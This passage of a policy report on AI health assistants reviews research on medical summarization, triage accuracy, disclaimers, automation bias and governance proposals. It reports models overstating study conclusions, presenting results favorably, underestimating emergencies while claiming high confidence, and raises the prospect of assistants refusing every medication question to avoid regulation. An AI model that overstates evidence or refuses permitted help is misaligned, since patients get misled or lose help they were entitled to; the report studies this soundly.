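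The first sentence leaves out the limits of AFIRE, which tested only rivaroxaban and excluded anyone who had ever had a clot in a stent. It presents one trial's result as a lasting fact about heart patients in general.

The second sentence matters more legally because it gives a user who made only request 1 something close to an answer to request 4. The company could still compare it to a line in a textbook, since it addresses patients in general. But a reader who takes both drugs would reasonably think it applied to them.

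Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models' summaries often overgeneralized the conclusions of medical studies. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one generalized conclusion, compared with 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries of them. The researchers counted the difference of 69 percentage points as overgeneralization. Overgeneralization rates for the three worst models, LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, ranged from 26% to 73%, depending on the instructions. The Claude models' rates were 20% or lower, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

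Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67% and ChatGPT-4o's from 45% to 60%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. The researchers compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test that explanation. Reducing the randomness of the models' wording worked much better, though most chatbot users cannot change that setting.

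The researchers also compared three models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. However, these experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalized more often.

The method measures wording, so it also counts some harmless sentences. For example, "Aspirin raises the risk of bleeding" is in the present tense and covers everyone, but doctors often say it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such statements can be justified, but argue that a user who asks for a summary should get the study's own conclusion. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared laypeople, scientists and language models and found that readers may also interpret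 these statements differently.

Recommendations were the rarest change and legally the most serious. The researchers' breakdown covers only the four older models. After a plain request, those models added a recommendation to between 3 and 6 of 200 summaries and removed one from between 4 and 10, so they had no general tendency to turn findings into advice. Still, 2% or 3% would be a very large number of summaries for a service that answers health questions from hundreds of millions of people.

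All of these models are now out of date, and the 2026 evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Faithful by Design* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize clinical trial records for three audiences, including patients. Of the six qualities scored, the models did worst at avoiding unsupported claims, which all three made regularly. They also tended to present results favorably. The summaries for patients contained slightly more unsupported claims than the others, perhaps because plain language requires more rewording.

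Zhang and colleagues report more encouraging results. About 4% of GPT-5.4's quoted claims and 8% of Claude Opus 5's were broader or stronger than their quotes. But guidelines already consist largely of recommendations, so this test could not measure how often a current model turns a trial's finding into a recommendation.

### Errors in human abstracts

The texts that models summarize have their own faults. Of the 100 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee took from general science journals, 88 contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical abstracts. Medical authors are more careful about generalizing, but they tend to present trial results in a way that misleads readers about how well a treatment works, which researchers call spin. Spin is most common in the conclusions, according to *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt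 and colleagues, 2026).

A model that repeated such a conclusion would score well on faithfulness but mislead the reader. The same could happen with Dromas and colleagues' conclusion about deaths.

Models have matched people at summarizing other kinds of text. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study in which models' summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as medical experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reached a similar result for a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation, but it compared too few summaries to show that the models were as good as the experts.

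### Retracted studies

A model can also accurately summarize a study that the journal has retracted. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues gave nine free AI tools five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). The tools had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, state whether it was retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools marketed for scientific research did not complete all five correctly for any paper. One of them, SciSpace, included the retracted paper in its overview without a warning for 8 of the 15.

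The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" instead of retracted counted as wrong. But ten of the papers were the most cited retracted papers on record, so a tool that misses them will probably miss obscure ones too.

Models without web access usually fail to recognize retracted articles. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three offline models about 161 well-known retracted articles, and in 82% to 88% of cases they replied that the article had not been retracted. Most users wouldn't think to ask whether an article had been retracted. When Thelwall's team had ChatGPT rate the quality of 217 retracted or disputed articles 30 times each, none of the 6,510 replies mentioned a problem, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

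Citing retracted papers should be one of the easier faults to fix. PubMed labels retracted papers, so an assistant that searches it could check each paper before citing it. The tools that Labenbacher and colleagues tested have since changed, and some may already make this check.

### Finding studies and combining them

A systematic review looks for every eligible study on a question, extracts the results and combines them. The first two steps seem to suit language models well. The developers of a system called otto-SR tested it on 32,357 search results from five reviews and 4,495 data points from seven, according to their abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. It used GPT-4.1 to choose studies and o3-mini to extract the data. UBC Wiki reports the scores beside those of human reviewers:

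| Task | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The developers then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous systematic reviews. According to the full paper of the same title, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. After two people checked the output, the results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in a third.

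These results are impressive for models that are now old, but the developers ran the tests themselves, and the human reviewers were graduate-level researchers, not necessarily experts. Other systems have done less well. For example, an open-source system built on o3 extracted data with about 75% accuracy.

Models have more trouble drawing conclusions from a group of studies. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested whether models could predict an update to a lymphoma guideline before it was published, when the trials behind it were already public. The models extracted data from single trials very accurately, but their predictions were 36.7% to 40% accurate. Predicting a guideline is a demanding test, because the experts who write one also rely on their own judgment and might not predict each other's conclusions well.

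The aspirin question requires the same kind of judgment. A model can copy the event rates in AQUATIC correctly and still give the trial too much weight for a patient without a stent.

### Independent tests of OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence did worse than general-purpose models in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that OpenEvidence got 89.6% of medical licensing questions right and Gemini got 97.4%, and that on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, OpenEvidence scored 62.6% and GPT scored 88.0%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians, and two outside experts told Spichak that this was the most convincing part of the study.

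OpenEvidence accused the researchers of a conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Even if true, this doesn't show that the scores are wrong. But neither exam questions nor HealthBench directly tests whether a summary matches the studies it cites.

In a blinded comparison, 149 practicing physicians came to the opposite conclusion, rating OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, source quality and three other measures. Most of the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, which may have favored it. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 earlier evaluations, found that the tool did best on questions that guidelines cover and was less consistent on complex cases. The aspirin question could be either kind,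 depending on the patient's stent.

OpenEvidence's references appear to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the cited papers supported the claims, so a cardiologist would still have to read the AQUATIC paper to find out whether it supports a sentence that cites it.

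## What patients and doctors do with AI answers

Whether a cardiologist opens the AQUATIC paper can matter as much as whether the assistant summarized it correctly. FDA's exemption for clinicians' software and the learned intermediary doctrine both depend on professionals using their own judgment. Disclaimers protect only the users who act on them. Courts and regulators treat a summary more leniently than advice, partly because the reader still has to decide what to do. Researchers have tested all these assumptions, but mostly with questions about symptoms and diagnoses, and often with models that companies have since replaced.

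### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. In 2024 they gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

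When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in no more than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition.

Users often left out important facts, including in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models therefore mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The users' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described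 the same kind of bleeding around the brain in similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These results weaken the assumption that it is safer to give people information and leave the decision to them than to tell them what to do. An assistant that lists the reasons for and against aspirin carries less legal risk than one that tells the user to stop taking it, but the user may then make the wrong choice. A direct answer isn't clearly better, though, since the models on their own chose the wrong action in over 40% of cases.

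Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that OpenAI said the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. The participants also described imagined symptoms, and someone really in pain might describe it differently. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether the models' users will do better.

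That caution seems justified, because test scores did not reliably predict how well people did with the same models. A model could get more than 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Replacing the participants with patients simulated by another language model also gave overly optimistic results, with the simulated patients naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A regulator that relied on either kind of test could miss the problems real users have.

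### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test run in January 2026, within days of the product's launch. The researchers wrote 60 cases and asked ChatGPT Health how urgently each patient needed care, varying details such as the patient's race, obstacles to getting care, and remarks that played the symptoms up or down. Across 960 answers, it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it also told 64% of patients who only needed to rest at home to do more, such as see a doctor.

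The 52% figure comes from a small part of the test. The study's published *Peer Review File* shows that 33 of 64 answers were wrong for two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In that case, ChatGPT Health identified a warning sign in the patient's blood test but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the researchers later tested four textbook emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, all 128 answers were correct.

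OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". For example, the researchers made the product choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this mattered. They gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and changed the wording of the cases and the form of the answers, but they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The table shows how often the models underestimated the urgency of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

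| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Urgency underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every mistake in the 50% row was advice to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency room immediately. Much of this advice was conditional. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told patients to check their blood sugar and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. A physician who reviewed 23 of the free-text answers, chosen to include difficult cases, considered 20 safe.

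OpenAI's objection therefore has some merit, and 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in an emergency. But a conditional answer is only safe if the patient can check the condition and acts on the result. "You can probably stop the aspirin unless a stent has ever clotted" is dangerous advice for someone who doesn't know their history.

Users also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to identify bad answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

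### How readers understand a general statement

A summary can influence what its reader decides even if it recommends nothing. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues found that laypeople considered unqualified statements about research more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. A patient who reads "anticoagulants alone are safer than anticoagulants with aspirin" may take it as a statement about their own case, while a cardiologist will probably think of exceptions.

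A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study cited earlier research in which patients were equally likely to follow a model's medical advice whether it was good or bad.

The legal distinction between information and advice has some meaning, because the reader of a general summary still makes the decision. But it protects patients less than it seems to if they read a general statement as advice about their own case. Specifying which patients a finding applies to, such as "in patients whose stent was more than six months old", might do more for safety than avoiding the word "should".

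### Fewer disclaimers, but plenty of referrals

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They checked whether the answers said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025. Only one model was from 2022, but the share also fell in each later year. Across the whole period, 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions, the category closest to the aspirin question, had a disclaimer.

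The researchers used the companies' developer interfaces, so they did not count the permanent notices on a chatbot's screen. They also did not count advice to see a doctor, which is still very common. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) reports on answers from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to 227 questions from real patients. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model advised consulting a professional, at least if symptoms got worse, and the advice was stronger for more urgent cases.

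AI answers mostly no longer include a disclaimer that the model is not a doctor, but they still recommend seeing one. The missing disclaimer matters more under the representation rule, but the referral probably helps the patient more. However, the patients in Reis's study all had undiagnosed symptoms, for which seeing a doctor is the obvious advice. The models also usually referred patients whose symptoms were not urgent, and people may learn to ignore advice that appears in almost every answer.

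### Whether warnings change what people do

A short warning seems to have little effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases with two possible diagnoses. After the students chose one, they read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. These students already gave the AI's advice little weight, so the warning could not have reduced their reliance by much. But Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues also found no significant effect on trust when they told readers that a chatbot's training data was uncertain. Their 508 participants were reading about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and most already had an opinion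 on the topic.

More detailed warnings do change attitudes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, divided 500 American adults into five groups. One saw only the standard notice at the bottom of the chat. The other four first worked through cards that explained particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer. Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with only the standard notice and 2.73 with the cards, and it was lower still when the cards were specifically about health. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew least about AI, who otherwise trusted it most.

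However, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The researchers measured participants' views but not their behavior, and few users would read a series of cards before asking a chatbot about aspirin.

Putting the doubt into the answer itself may be more practical. In *I’m Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. They were less likely to agree with the system when its answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Saying which fact about the patient is missing might have a similar effect, but the experiment tested general expressions of doubt.

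A user can also doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still reach the wrong conclusion. A June 2026 review of research treated these steps separately and found that warnings had weak and mixed effects, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026). Most of the studies reviewed measured only whether people relied on the AI. A company can prove in court that a user saw its disclaimer, but there is little evidence that seeing a disclaimer makes users safer.

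### How well doctors catch wrong answers

Doctors are better placed than patients to notice an AI's mistakes, but they often follow them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which doctors trained in using AI could choose to consult a model's recommendations. The recommendations contained errors for one group but not for the control group. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the control group and 14 percentage points lower in the group with flawed recommendations. AI-Rx attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI recommendations, so the trial shows how much flawed recommendations can reduce accuracy. It doesn't show whether doctors do better without AI.

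*Augmentation or erosion* summarizes an experiment with mammograms in which the effect was much larger. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment did not test a language model, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose doctors' trust quickly. Still, even experienced radiologists often accepted a wrong answer about an image they could see for themselves.

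Other studies found less automation bias. Kıyak's medical students rarely changed their minds, perhaps because they had already committed to a diagnosis. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which a chatbot interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help did not detectably differ in diagnosis, tests or treatment from those of doctors without it, which is some evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot.

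Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial's 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors in these trials had trouble both rejecting an assistant's mistakes and accepting its good answers.

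### Whether explanations and sources help

Congress expected clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but doing so does not reliably protect them from accepting a wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. A fluent explanation of why a patient should stop aspirin could have the same effect, especially if it leaves out that the patient has a stent.

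Citations might work better than explanations because a doctor can check them against something outside the model. The evidence is thin, as the June review also concluded, but *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. That supports the FDA's preference for links to full study reports, since a cardiologist is more likely to check AQUATIC if the paper opens in one click and the relevant passage is easy to find.

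These experiments suggest that passing the legal test is a poor guide to how many errors doctors will catch, though they do not show that the test is wrong.

### Where AI assistance improved care

The most encouraging evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits, some with clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult and some with clinicians who did not. The tool uses an OpenAI model to look for possible mistakes as clinicians fill in the patient's record, and alerts them only when it finds one. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

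OpenAI helped run the study. Because the reviewers judged written records, some of the improvement may reflect better notes. The study also did not establish that patients recovered better. But it took place in working clinics with real patients, so it is more informative about everyday care than most experiments with invented cases.

AI Consult's design may also explain part of its success, because clinicians decide first and then see the software's comments, which they can compare with their own judgment. A cardiologist could use an aspirin tool in the same way, recording a plan to continue both drugs before seeing an alert that the patient's stent is four years old.

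Trials with invented cases have also found benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later trial in which doctors using GPT-4 made modestly better decisions about patient care in cases where information arrived in stages. It also cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they have been trained in AI or when the software is built into their workflow. Training did not prevent automation bias in the trial with flawed recommendations, so it may help doctors use good advice more than it protects them from bad advice.

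The case for patients using AI is strongest when they would otherwise get no care. People without regular access to primary care are especially likely to ask chatbots for medical advice, according to a survey that Reis cites. DHInsights (2026) cites OpenAI's figures on people who use ChatGPT for health questions outside clinic hours or far from a hospital. These figures measure demand but not whether the answers helped.

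Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that advice from these tools is "substantially better than nothing" and better than advice from a second cousin. Adam Rodman, who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, discourages people from using it to judge emergencies but recommends it before or after a doctor's appointment. The aspirin question suits Rodman's approach because a stable patient can usually wait to discuss a summary of the trials with a cardiologist.

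Wachter's comparison is harder to test. The control group in the Oxford trial could search the internet, and people with chatbots did no better. Someone who cannot see a doctor can usually search the internet too, so a fair test of a current model would have to measure whether it helps that person more than a search engine does.

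## Proposals for governing AI health assistants

Proposals for governing AI health assistants differ mainly in who checks the advice and when. Examiners could test an assistant before anyone uses it, doctors could check its answers one at a time, or courts could decide afterwards whether a company should pay for a mistake. Most concern AI that advises or treats individual patients, and few deal directly with summaries of medical research.

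### Licensing AI as states license doctors

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper cites two recent studies that describe generative AI as too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device rules. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that both instead propose regulation modeled on medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice, regular re-testing and public reporting. The two are most likely an article by Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal and one by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, judging by the works Innolitics lists among FDA's sources.

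Patel and Blumenthal propose that AI tools for clinical use pass the certification exams that doctors take, work under expert clinicians as residents do, and requalify over time. They call this "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism" (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). The FDA could run it, or a new public-private board could certify products and decertify bad ones. Patel works on digital health regulation at Google, one of the companies that would be reviewed, so their preference for something looser than regulation is not surprising.

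Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel want a binding system. Bergman explained how it would work for a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors, in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, a post from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania:

1. The AI scores at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams.
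2. It works in the clinic under supervision, and human clinicians review its cases until it has performed well enough with a set number of patients.
3. It receives a license for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The license lasts a year or two, and monitoring continues throughout.

Under the plan, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to run the system, fund it with developers' fees, and make its certificates binding on the states. The plan covers autonomous clinical AI, which the article's opening defines as agents that decide on care "without per-case clinician review" (reposted in Hodges, 2026, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*).

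An earlier plan by Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, divides oversight differently. The FDA would keep testing products before sale, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. Selected health systems would supervise the trial period, and state medical boards could handle discipline under a federal coordinating body. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* reproduces the plan's details. A regulator could put an AI system on probation, order a fix, or suspend its license, and would publish these actions. Each hospital would still decide what a licensed system could do on its wards.

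The exam is the weakest part of these plans. Current models already do very well on licensing questions, so the exam would exclude few of them. As the Oxford trial showed, it also wouldn't reveal how well patients do when they use the product. An exam question about aspirin states whether the patient's stent has clotted before, which a real patient may not think to mention.

Supporters can reply that the supervised period is meant to address this, which is a good answer if the reviewers watch real patients use the product. The harder problem is that licensing assumes the license-holder stays much the same, while a company can replace its model overnight. With annual re-testing, the new model could go unexamined for months. The regulator would probably have to require a new test after every major change, which would be expensive and slow down improvements.

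### State license bills and the Healthy Technology Act

Some conservative policy groups also want licenses for AI, with terms much friendlier to developers. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would set up a Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice that includes technologists and clinicians. The board would have to decide on each application within 90 days of its completion. Any rule that restricted what AI may do or limited entry to the market would need a two-thirds vote, so a majority that thought a product unsafe might be unable to adopt a rule against it.

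The American Legislative Exchange Council's *Clinical AI Services Act* would make AI a new class of health care provider and let states pay for its services. It calls autonomous AI a "professional clinical service rather than a federally regulated commercial device". Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* proposed a similar license and board in 2026.

A state cannot exempt a product from federal device law by calling it a provider. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Payne that it is a fallacy to treat "device" and "provider" as alternatives, since a product that practices medicine can still be a device. Bergman would rather have states regulate supervision, transparency and insurance coverage than certify AI's competence. Bressman accepts that states want to move faster than Congress, but thinks they should set clear standards themselves rather than leave the terms to developers.

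Congress could resolve part of the conflict by passing the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025. The bill would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if state law authorizes the system to prescribe and FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it (PolicySoup, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*). Doctronic's software in Utah might fail the first condition because it relies on a temporary waiver, and it would fail the second unless FDA cleared it.

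The bill sets no exam or trial period, so the safety of AI prescribing would depend on what each state and the FDA required. Physicians who study AI told Stewart (2025), in *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine*, that more research is needed before AI writes prescriptions, if it ever should. The bill has not left committee, according to PolicySoup, and will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it. It would not affect request 4, because people can stop taking aspirin without a prescriber's permission.

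### Regulating patients' assistants as medical devices

Other critics think FDA already has the power it needs and isn't using it. Robertson told Payne that the agency is giving companies "carte blanche" even though Congress was clear about FDA's authority. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, added that the statute's exemptions for software do not cover autonomous AI. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* describes an October 2025 report that also recommends expanding FDA's role. The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organization in the country, favors what it calls "risk-based" FDA oversight of generative AI.

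Under this approach, a company would have to produce more evidence as its assistant became more directive and its mistakes more dangerous, as in FDA's proposed grid. Covington points out that FDA has not said how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

The FDA's proposed tests resemble the licensing plans, except that the agency would examine a product for one intended use, while Bergman's office would license an AI to provide a range of care.

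FDA also raised the idea of a voluntary file in which the developer of a general model would confidentially describe the model's training data, known failures in health care and planned updates to the agency. Companies that build on the model could then refer to the file in their own applications to the agency. Innolitics notes that FDA recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

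Gottlieb's objection to reviewing clinicians' software before sale also applies to assistants for patients. He writes that makers of electronic health records have already kept useful analysis out of their products to avoid regulation. Makers of patients' assistants could similarly have them refuse every question about medication. FDA's proposed tests partly address this, because an assistant that refuses too much would also fail.

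A more serious weakness is that the intended-use rule rewards companies for not mentioning medical uses. The proposal works only if the FDA also looks at what assistants regularly tell people.

### Punishing only false credentials and deception

The lightest approach would act only when a product misrepresents itself, without restricting the health information it provides. California, Oregon and Tennessee already have title rules of this kind, in addition to their other laws. Athni's *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* describes a federal version, the CHATBOT Act (H.R. 7985), which would prohibit AI systems from impersonating licensed professionals.

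Companies can comply cheaply with a ban on false claims, and after *Chiles* such a ban is much easier to defend in court than a ban on advice. Some cases would still be hard, including characters that users write themselves and Doctronic's "AI doctor". Athni notes that the "AI doctor" comes with disclaimers that it is unlicensed and does not practice medicine or give medical advice.

This approach would miss most of the harm patients have alleged so far. Scott Winters, for example, objects mainly to the diagnosis and plan he says ChatGPT gave him. In their essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen conclude that cases without false credentials may need rules written for conversational AI.

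Defenders could answer that adults should be free to take advice from anyone who doesn't lie to them, as they are in Britain. But Britain combines that freedom with medical device law, and a chatbot that gives bad advice about aspirin reaches far more people than a neighbor does.

### Requiring a licensed professional for individual advice

OpenAI has a written rule of this kind. Its usage policies of October 29, 2025 barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Read literally, the rule allows requests 1 and 2 and forbids a patient from making request 4 without a licensed professional involved.

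The product works differently, because no professional sees the tailored replies in Health in ChatGPT before the user does. The policy also puts the duty on the user, the person least able to tell which advice requires a license, which varies by state law. A company that followed its own policy would make the assistant stop at request 3 or pass request 4 to a clinician.

The AMA comes closest to proposing such a rule for everyone. In June 2026 its delegates voted to lobby for laws requiring AI tools to "be used at the direction of the treating physician" and to have auditable safety data, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report. One delegate described an AI program that mistook a patient's hemoglobin level of 11.2 for a long-term blood sugar result and diagnosed diabetes. The American Academy of Family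 Physicians preferred more study to a resolution, but supports AI "where physicians can verify the output".

The AMA has not entirely ruled out independent AI. The same resolution directs the organization to study the licensing of autonomous AI. A newer policy, described in AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, rules out AI as a physician. But Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that an October framework for AI agents requires them to earn clinical authority through evidence, which implies that some could. The AMA represents doctors, whose work these products might replace, so its arguments should be examined closely. Still, the hemoglobin mistake would be just as dangerous if a software company had reported it.

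State medical boards have not settled on a position. Their national organization, the Federation of State Medical Boards, set up a group in May 2026 to draft recommendations or model guidelines. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) emphasizes AI that performs clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision". The group will also look at services sold directly to consumers.

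In Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, eleven organizations, including patient advocates and unions, ask the federation to go further and urge boards to oppose programs like Utah's until their legality and safety have been reviewed. The organizations also want a licensed clinician who has assessed the patient to be responsible for every diagnosis, treatment recommendation and prescription. They say clinics should record what information the AI used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded, and should tell patients how much a physician reviewed.

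The main danger in relying on a professional, as the letter itself notes, is that busy doctors approve whatever the software suggests. The letter proposes requiring clinics to document when doctors override or reject the AI. This would help an investigator, but it adds work. Chevon Rariy, who sits on the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, told Craven that asking burnt-out clinicians to audit every output is not realistic.

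People without a doctor would lose the most under this rule. Bergman argues that AI which only assists clinicians can never close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians limits how many patients it can reach. But Leanna Knight, an AMA delegate, fears that poorer communities will get "algorithmic care" while others see physicians. Both concerns are reasonable. A compromise is possible for aspirin, because a stable patient can usually wait for a pharmacist or nurse to check the answer. UpDoc's insulin app shows that a clinician can also set the limits in advance instead of reviewing each reply.

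### Relying on lawsuits, with or without a safe harbor

Courts could also do most of the regulating, by making companies pay damages when careless advice injures someone. This needs no new agency and doesn't restrict harmless speech. Bressman and colleagues suggest how to divide liability within a licensing system. When an AI works under supervision or performs a higher-risk function, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable. As the AI gained autonomy, liability would shift to the developer. The AMA also calls for "clear accountability" in its own framework for clinical AI.

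Lawsuits help only patients who can prove what happened. Public Citizen and its co-signers worry that some AI vendors use contracts to protect themselves while patients struggle to get the records they would need. Requiring assistants to keep logs and give patients copies would make liability work much better, whatever else a legislature decided.

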